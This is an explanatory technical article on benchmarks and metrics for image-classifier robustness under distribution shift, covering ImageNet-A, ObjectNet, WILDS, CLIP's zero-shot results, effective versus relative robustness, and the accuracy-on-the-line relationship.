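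The researchers looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and noticed that models often relied on backgrounds and surroundings. Networks tended to label images containing a feeder as "hummingbird" and images containing wood as "nail". Across a series of video frames, they labeled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

ImageNet-A measures accuracy on the difficult photographs that remain after filtering. For dragonflies, the first two filtering steps alone removed 89% of the downloads. The low scores at launch therefore do not mean that networks failed on 98% of the photographs they would meet outside ImageNet.

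### ObjectNet

Most photographs online show objects in their usual place and the right way up. To break that pattern, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. A phone app named an object without showing an example, then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box showed how to hold or place the object. The app chose these settings at random, so a chair was as likely to be assigned to lie on its side in a bathroom as to stand upright in a living room.

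Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000. A common reason for rejection was that people without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The checkers kept hard-to-recognise pictures to avoid favouring easy ones.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, and researchers test ImageNet classifiers on the 113 that match ImageNet classes. Those 113 contain 18,574 pictures, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Barbu and colleagues tested six leading classifiers, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, and found that they scored 40 to 45 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. Newer models did better on both sets, but the gap remained large.

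The recorded settings let researchers see how accuracy depends on the room, angle or rotation, which they can't do with a collection of web photographs. The licence forbids using the pictures to train or tune any model. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide so that developers can recognise it if it turns up in a web collection. Testers remove the border before they run a model.

Researchers disagree about what the accuracy drop on ObjectNet measures. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the pictures show cluttered scenes, and that a fair test of recognition would give the model only the part of the picture containing the object. On this view, a model that names the table under a teapot has failed to guess which object it was meant to name. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly central and unobstructed, with many uncluttered backgrounds. Both descriptions can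 be true of different pictures, so the drop probably comes partly from clutter and partly from the unusual poses.

The set is also limited to indoor objects that a person can safely pick up and turn, so it does not measure how well a model recognises animals, vehicles or buildings.

### WILDS

These five sets measure how well a model recognises ImageNet classes in unfamiliar pictures. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead tests models on tasks that people want them to do in practice. It contains ten datasets, six of them image datasets, assembled with the help of specialists. Each has a shift that users of such a model would face. WILDS also supplies training data, so a model learns the task before it is tested.

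Every example has a label and a domain, which is the hospital, camera or region it came from. In one type of test, the training and test domains are different:

- Camelyon17 asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. Models train on samples from three hospitals, and researchers use a fourth for validation and a fifth for the test.
- iWildCam asks which animal appears in a camera-trap picture. There are 243 cameras for training, 32 for validation and 48 for the test, all in different places.

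In the other type, called subpopulation shift, the test domains also appear in the training data but in different proportions. FMoW, a set of satellite images labelled by land use, combines both types. Its test images come from later years than its training images, and models should do well in every region of the world.

The metric depends on what each dataset is meant to test. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracy for Camelyon17, accuracy in the worst region for FMoW, and macro F1 for iWildCam. F1 combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages this score over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

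Average and worst-group accuracy can disagree because the average depends on how many pictures each group has. If group d makes up a share q(d) of the test and the model's accuracy on it is A(d), then

average accuracy = sum of q(d) · A(d) over all groups

worst-group accuracy = the smallest A(d)

In an example that Koh and colleagues give for FMoW, a model is right on 55.3% of pictures from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022) reports 34,816 training pictures from Europe and only 1,582 from Africa. These are about 45% and 2% of the total. Suppose a test had the same mix, and a new model gained one point in Europe and lost ten in Africa. The average would change by

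0.45 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.25 points

The new model would have a better average but a much worse result for African users. Reporting only the worst group's score also has a drawback, because that score may be based on few pictures and so vary more by chance.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift clearly lowered performance. They left out others, including one on recognising objects seen from a car in different places, because accuracy hardly fell. Researchers can therefore use WILDS to study how to deal with harmful shifts, but not to estimate how often a change of hospital or camera lowers performance.

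### Scores on the five sets for ImageNet classifiers

Models now score much higher on these sets than they did when the sets were released. The table gives an early result for each set and later results for two zero-shot models. The figures for CLIP ViT-B/16, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The figures for CoCa come from its 2022 paper and are for the model before fine-tuning.

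| Test set | Early result | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16, adapted with TPS | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.1% (ResNet-50) | 66.7% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.0% (AlexNet) | 46.1% | 50.3% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-A | about 2% (DenseNet-121) | 47.9% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| ObjectNet | 40–45 points below ImageNet | – | – | 82.7% |
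| ImageNet-C | 39% (ResNet-50) | 25.5% | 27.4% | – |

CLIP scores nine points lower than ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet but 38 points higher on ImageNet-R. Some of that lead must come from CLIP's training data, 400 million captioned web images, because such collections include art and toys. Both zero-shot models score higher on ImageNet-R than on clean ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has a fifth as many classes, and they are easier to tell apart. The higher scores therefore don't mean that cartoons are easier to classify than photographs.

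The ImageNet-C row needs the most caution. ResNet-50's 39% is an average over all five corruption strengths, calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures. CLIP's 25.5% is so low that it probably covers only the highest strength, as is usual in such research. The two numbers therefore don't show that CLIP is worse than ResNet-50 at recognising corrupted images.

The TPS column uses another procedure, test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during the test using the test pictures but not their labels. For each picture, TPS makes slightly altered copies and shifts CLIP's internal representations of the class names until CLIP's predictions on the copies become more confident. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on four natural shifts (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2).

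*Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain of 9.8 points for the same CLIP model on shifted versions of ImageNet, and a gain of 5.7 points for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14. The method trains a small network on each test picture to imitate CLIP's internal features, then uses that network's answer. These adapted scores belong in a separate column from ordinary zero-shot scores because the model gets extra computation for every picture.

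A method that raises accuracy on one test set can also sharply lower it on others, so results from a single set can mislead. Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 adaptation methods. One of them, BCA, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.9% to 56.1% but lowered it from 46.1% to 35.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 25.5% to 3.9% on ImageNet-C.

### Common image edits in 2026

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (April 2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured how much milder damage affects large pretrained models. They used nine of ImageNet-C's corruption types, each at five evenly spaced settings within a range they consider realistic for image editing. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified the pictures zero-shot. For DINOv2 ViT-g/14, a larger model that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, they added a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

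| Change to the picture | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | DINOv2 ViT-g/14, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Elastic distortion | 63.5% | 85.0% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

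CLIP lost 4.5 points on average and DINOv2 lost 1.9. These figures are based on plain accuracies at milder settings, so they can't be converted to an mCE or compared with the 25.5% above. The two models are also hard to compare directly because they differ in size, training method and whether they had a classifier trained on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues also compared similar-sized versions of DINOv2 and CLIP without using a classifier. Both models turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other programs can use for classification. The researchers computed the embeddings of all the altered versions of a picture and found the smallest ball that contains them. A radius of 0 means that the alterations didn't change the embedding, and 1 is the largest possible value. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14. Under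 defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2. Neither model is more robust in general, so the better choice depends on the kind of damage the user expects.

The loss also depends on what the pictures show, so a small loss on ImageNet doesn't guarantee a small loss elsewhere. With the same range of frost, DINOv2 lost 3.0 points on ImageNet and 9.1 on Food101, a set of food photographs.

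### Which sets still leave room

The largest models have little room left to improve on ImageNet-R. CoCa scored 96.5% in 2022, missing about 1,050 pictures. ImageNet-A is also near its limit, since CoCa's 90.2% matches the estimated accuracy of graduate students. That estimate is rough, so a model could still exceed it, but the set can no longer show differences as large as those it showed in 2019.

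ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch left more room for improvement, with CoCa misclassifying 17% and 22% of their images, respectively. The true room is smaller because some labels are wrong, and newer models may have reduced it further. On corruption tests, the room left depends on the strength of the corruption. DINOv2 lost half a point or less to moderate changes in contrast and fog, so those can hardly separate strong models any more, but it still lost around four points to blur.

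All five sets are still useful to a developer choosing among smaller models. CLIP ViT-B/16, for example, misclassifies about half of the images in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

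## How can robustness be told apart from accuracy?

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted pictures, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The first model loses less accuracy, but the second is more accurate on both the original and the shifted pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues use this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) to show that a model's rank by accuracy on shifted pictures partly reflects how accurate it is in general. They would call the first model more robust, and they propose a way to measure by how much.

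### Effective and relative robustness

When researchers plot the shifted accuracy of many ordinary ImageNet classifiers against their clean accuracy, the points usually lie close to a line. This line predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy, and a robust model lies above the line.

The fit is best when both axes use the logit scale:

logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

The fraction compares right answers with wrong ones. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, because it halves the errors. The scale also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%.

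Taori and colleagues fit the line only to standard models, which learned from ImageNet's own training images without any technique meant to make them robust. If the line has slope w and intercept b, the predicted shifted accuracy β(x) for a clean accuracy x follows from

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

The effective robustness ρ of a model f is the difference between its actual and predicted shifted accuracy:

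ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_clean(f))

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, publish a line that makes it possible to work through an example. They fitted it to the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and found w = 0.76 and b = −1.49. The zero-shot model CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 75% on ImageNet and 72% on the five shifted sets, so

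logit(0.75) = ln 3 = 1.099

0.76 × 1.099 − 1.49 = −0.655

β(0.75) = 1 / (1 + e^0.655) = 0.34

ρ = 0.72 − 0.34 = 0.38

A standard model with CLIP's clean accuracy would get about 34% of the shifted pictures right, and CLIP gets 38 points more. The same calculation for two other models gives:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
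| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 75% | 72% | 34% | 38 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85% | 67% | 46% | 21 points |

High effective robustness doesn't make a model good, because a model can gain it by becoming less accurate. If the ResNet-50 in the table guessed at random on half of all pictures, it would score about 35% on ImageNet and 15% on the shifted sets. The line predicts 12% on the shifted sets for a model with 35% ImageNet accuracy, so guessing would raise the model's effective robustness from 0 to almost 3 points.

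Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention brings. If f is the original model and f′ the altered one, then

τ(f′) = acc_shifted(f′) − acc_shifted(f)

Making a ResNet-50 guess half the time lowers its accuracy on shifted data by 15 points, which gives a relative robustness of −15 points. Fine-tuning CLIP raises clean accuracy by 10 points but lowers accuracy on shifted data by 5, so its relative robustness is −5 points. A useful intervention should raise both effective robustness and accuracy on shifted data.

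### 204 models and few robust ones

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings. The collection includes 78 standard models, 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. The interventions included training the network to resist attacks, altering the training images and, in a few cases, changing the network's design.

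The natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames. For each video set, the researchers first tested whether a model could recognise the object in a single frame, then whether it could also recognise it in every nearby frame, up to ten before and ten after. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, pictures repainted in other styles, and adversarial attacks.

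On most of the natural shifts, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. For the standard models, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet. Newer network designs improved on shifted pictures only as much as their higher clean accuracy would predict.

The table shows how some of the other models performed on ImageNetV2. AugMix blends several altered copies of each training image, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a second network that the researchers have modified.

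| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No intervention* | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| *Altered training images* | | | |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 60.2% | 39.4% | +1.4 |
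| *More training data* | | | |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.2 |
| Noisy Student, 300 million Google images | 88.3% | – | +1.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 84.2% | 63.2% | +1.5 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. Two other ordinary ResNet-50s in the collection, which differ from the first only in details of training, scored −0.6 and −0.4. The network trained on repainted images is above the line, but that training lowered its clean accuracy by 16 points.

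Training on extra data was the only intervention that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, but it didn't always work. Two of the networks in the table were trained on the same 300 million Google images, and one of them gained no effective robustness. The gains were also small. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts a loss of 8.6.

To test whether the amount of training data alone affects robustness, the researchers trained some networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet's training images and others on only 125 to 500 of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. They caution that they tested only datasets smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data might have a different effect on models close to the highest possible clean accuracy.

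Training networks against attacks had mixed results on the videos. On one of the two sets, the effective robustness of these networks averaged 6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy across nearby frames than standard models with the same single-frame accuracy. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50s trained this way averaged −8.5 points, meaning an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised more objects even when judged by its worst frame.

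These techniques worked better on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points while raising accuracy on the shifted images by 5.7 points. Some models trained on more data reached as much as 29.1 points, though their training images may have included paintings and toys.

### Synthetic robustness as a guide to natural robustness

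Although synthetic tests are easy to make, gains on them don't always carry over to natural shifts. In the table, DeepAugment and AugMix together raise ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by almost 17 points, but the network ends up no higher than the line on ImageNetV2.

Across all the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Without correcting for clean accuracy, the correlation would look strong because more accurate models score higher on both tests.

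Some individual corruptions gave a stronger correlation than the average of all of them. For brightness, the correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 was as high as 0.56. But a network trained on brightened images was no more robust on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary one, so the correlation doesn't show how to make a network more robust. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point when the researchers changed the saturation of the test images, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On video frames it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

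A developer who expects blurry or badly compressed pictures should still test on those specific corruptions, and resistance to attacks still matters for security. But these results are evidence against using an average over many corruptions as a substitute for testing on unfamiliar photographs.

### What CLIP changed

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP models scored far above the line. They were trained contrastively, learning to match each image with its own caption rather than with the captions of other images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between clean and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

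They also trained a simple classifier on top of their best model, using ImageNet's labels and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The table compares both versions with Noisy Student, the most accurate ImageNet model in the earlier collection.

| Test set | Noisy Student | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP with an ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
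| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 71.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |

Zero-shot CLIP trails Noisy Student by 12 points on clean ImageNet but leads by an average of 2.5 points on the shifted test sets. Adding the ImageNet classifier raises clean accuracy by 9.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but lowers accuracy on four of the five shifted sets. The exception is ImageNetV2, whose makers followed ImageNet's procedure for collecting images. The new classifier had evidently learned patterns that help mainly with images collected that way.

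Radford and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer labelled examples per class. With 16 examples, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. As the number of examples grew, clean accuracy rose and effective robustness shrank.

Part of CLIP's advantage comes from flexible class names. An ImageNet classifier has no class for "person", so on one video test the researchers had to combine its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person". Giving CLIP each test set's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain coming from a few sets whose classes don't match ImageNet's. On ObjectNet, using these names added 2.3 points, which accounts for over a third of the 6-point difference between the two versions of CLIP in the table.

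CLIP's robustness also appears to be limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms that CLIP models have higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, but finds that they are generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models on the other shifts in its benchmark.

### Why CLIP is more robust

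CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so its success had several possible explanations. Radford and colleagues had already found that the size and design of the network made no difference to robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five remaining explanations: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the wording of the class names at test time, and the contrastive training method.

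They set aside the number of images because of Taori and colleagues' experiments with parts of ImageNet.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers traced 463,622 labeled ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. This text contained the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained one network to match the images with the text and another to predict the class labels of the same images. On most of the natural shifts, both kinds of network fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under the shift, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's trained text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

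A second experiment used a dataset that does produce robust CLIP models, YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. They used the captions only to look up class names.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
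|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second network came close to CLIP in accuracy and had similar effective robustness, without a language model.

The researchers varied the wording at test time, trying over a hundred combinations of class names and surrounding phrases, including random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. The researchers also tested several networks that had learned from ImageNet's images by contrastive methods without captions, and found little or no effective robustness.

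The remaining explanation is the distribution of the training images. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on a wide variety of web images without paying anyone to label them.

The first experiment is strong evidence against captions as the main cause of CLIP's robustness, because it held the images fixed. It is less clear what makes a training distribution good for robustness. Fang and colleagues call CLIP's data more diverse, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity by itself. Their networks were also far less accurate than OpenAI's. The one trained on Flickr text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of captions that appears only at a much larger scale.

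*CLIMP* (2026) claims instead that a network's design can matter more than the amount of data. It replaces CLIP's usual transformer with Mamba, a different type of network, and reports an average accuracy of 35.2% on five variants of ImageNet, 2 points above the best transformer. This lead doesn't show that the Mamba network lies above the line, because higher clean accuracy could also produce it.

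Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of robustness inside the networks, which would help when no shifted test images are available. In many zero-shot CLIP models, a few of the numbers that describe an image are far larger than the rest. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell curve and higher when there are extreme values. A zero-shot version of CoCa had a kurtosis of 15.5 and an effective robustness of 34 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet had values near 3 and no effective robustness, so a high value is a hopeful sign. A low value doesn't rule robustness out, though, because fine-tuning lowered CoCa's kurtosis to 4.6 but left it with 21 points of effective robustness.

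### The baseline and the missing common reference

Effective robustness is measured relative to a baseline, and researchers don't all fit the baseline to the same models. Taori and colleagues fitted it to standard models only, so a typical ImageNet classifier scores about zero. If the fit also includes models trained on web data, the line moves up and ImageNet classifiers fall below it. Another difficulty is that Noisy Student has higher clean accuracy than any standard model in the collection, so predicting its score requires extending the line past the data. The line may also bend or fail to hold under some kinds of shift.

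A more serious problem arises when models are trained on different data. ImageNet's validation images resemble the training data of an ImageNet classifier, but not that of a model trained on other web images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that this difference can reverse which model appears more robust.

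One study compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. Among networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, those trained on YFCC mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2. The researchers then built a second clean test set from YFCC pictures, which they labelled by matching captions to class names. When they compared networks with the same accuracy on this second set, those trained on ImageNet mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2.

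A network does worse on a clean test set that differs from its training data. Its low clean accuracy leads to a low prediction for its accuracy under distribution shift, which the network then easily exceeds.

Shi and colleagues therefore use both clean sets at once. If x is a model's accuracy on one and y its accuracy on the other, the prediction becomes

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

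This describes a plane instead of a line. The plane was fitted to networks trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two, then fitted again with 15 million pictures from LAION in place of YFCC. The table shows average effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points.

| Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|
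| *ImageNet and YFCC compared* | | |
| ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| *ImageNet and LAION compared* | | |
| ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

With both references, the advantage of the web-trained networks practically disappears and the predictions become much better. On ImageNet-R, the line explains 22% of the variation among the networks in the LAION comparison, and the plane 98%.

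The plane also worked for models that the researchers had not used to fit it, so its success is not only due to the second predictor, which would improve almost any fit. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. Some models kept a small advantage. For example, averaging the parameters of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning left 4.7 points of effective robustness on LAION-trained models. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of an averaged model.

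Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers once both references are considered. This fits the finding that captions and contrastive training add little, but it changes how to interpret the role of training data. On this view, a LAION model does well on drawings to the extent that it does well on pictures like those in LAION.

Correcting for the score on the second reference, a test set drawn from LAION, may remove part of what ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are meant to test. Web collections contain art and toys, so that score may already reflect some of the ability to recognise drawings. Shi and colleagues assume that their clean sets are much closer to each other than to the shifted sets, but acknowledge that the shifted sets may be more familiar to web-trained models. Some test pictures may also be in the web data. Shi and colleagues'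 method also requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out OpenAI's own CLIP because its data are private.

Crabbé and colleagues know of this result but still use ImageNet as the only reference, since they want to explain what happens when a model moves from ImageNet's pictures to others. That is reasonable for choosing a model, because someone who needs to classify drawings benefits from CLIP's higher accuracy, whatever its cause. For testing whether a new training method produces robustness, it is better to use the two references, and better still to compare models trained on the same images with and without the new method.

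### Ratio and residual

Some researchers divide shifted accuracy by clean accuracy, instead of subtracting a prediction, to get the share of its accuracy that a model keeps. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, calls this ratio "effective robustness" and notes that the term usually means something else.

The ratio is easy to understand and needs no baseline models, but it doesn't separate robustness from accuracy. Models that lie exactly on the line published by Crabbé and colleagues all have an effective robustness of zero in the original sense, yet their ratios rise with clean accuracy:

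| Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy on the line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 0.39 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 39% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 54% | 0.61 |

The two measures can also put models in a different order. Crabbé and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 that had learned from two billion LAION images before fine-tuning on ImageNet, and a zero-shot ResNet-50 that had learned from 12 million captioned images:

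| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Ratio | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 81% | 58% | 0.72 | 40% | 18 points |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 36% | 27% | 0.75 | 13% | 14 points |

The ResNet-50 is more robust when measured by the ratio, because it keeps three quarters of its accuracy, but the ViT-B/16 is more robust when measured by the residual, because it exceeds its predicted accuracy by more. The ViT-B/16 also classifies about twice as many of the shifted pictures correctly as the ResNet-50, a difference that neither measure captures.

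In Ponnock's own study, switching from ratios to residuals reversed a trend. Ponnock trained small networks on 100 ImageNet classes to copy another network's attention maps, which record which parts of an image a network uses. Across 15 runs, networks that trained for longer had higher ratios, with a correlation of 0.98. With residuals, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on which models set the baseline. Longer training had raised shifted accuracy, but by less than the rise in clean accuracy would predict. The residuals are rough because the baseline is based on at most 24 models, with clean accuracies between 82% and 89%.

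For the main comparisons, Ponnock saved each network every five epochs (passes through the training data) and compared networks at points where their clean accuracy was nearly equal. When clean accuracy is equal, the ratio, the residual and plain shifted accuracy all rank the networks in the same order, so no baseline is needed. This works best for networks trained on the same data. Two networks trained on different data can match on ImageNet's pictures but differ widely on LAION's, so comparing them still requires choosing a clean reference.

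## If clean accuracy predicts robustness, why test it separately?

Accuracy under distribution shift depends so closely on clean accuracy that researchers measure effective robustness from a line relating the two. If models with higher clean accuracy nearly always do better under shift, the ImageNet validation set already ranks them by robustness, and developers could skip separate robustness tests.

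There is strong evidence that clean accuracy predicts robustness to many distribution shifts. However, the ranking of models can reverse when a shift changes a cue that they rely on. Clean accuracy is also little help in predicting which models are more robust when their clean accuracies are nearly equal, as they are at the top of ImageNet.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They tested each model on held-out images from its training dataset and on images from a shifted dataset, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

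They used the probit scale, which closely resembles the logit scale. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

probit(x) = Φ⁻¹(x)

An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% a probit of 1 and 98% a probit of about 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains on this scale.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
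|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | Altered lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
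| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, optimizer or training time moved it along the line but not off it, as did training on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10.

A simple mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the pictures of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier looks along one direction θ, of length 1, and has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). A shift then multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy is

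Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ) )

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. That leaves

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(clean accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy falls to 82% and one with 80% falls to 72%, so their order stays the same.

The derivation assumes that Δ is unrelated to the classifiers. If the shift changes the feature they use, θ·Δ is no longer small, and the classifiers that rely most on that feature can lose the most accuracy.

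Miller and colleagues also found cases where clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task from WILDS, models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation. For CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures. Under the same corruptions, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was closer to linear for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

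Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should not work only on clean accuracy, because some shifts show no linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy, and where there is a trend, pretraining on other data can move models off it.

### A background cue that stops working

Suppose two classifiers have to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. One classifier uses only the background and is right 95% of the time. The other uses only the animal's shape and is right 80% of the time. In a new set of pictures, most of the backgrounds are swapped:

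| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 10% |
| Shape | 80% | 80% |

Anyone who chooses by clean accuracy gets the classifier that is wrong nine times out of ten on the new pictures.

Real classifiers use a mixture of cues. If a classifier follows the background on a randomly chosen share w of the pictures and the shape on the rest, its accuracies in per cent are

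clean = 80 + 15w

shifted = 80 − 70w

Using the background more lowers shifted accuracy by 70/15, or about 4.7, points for each point of clean accuracy it adds, so classifiers with different values of w lie on a downward-sloping line.

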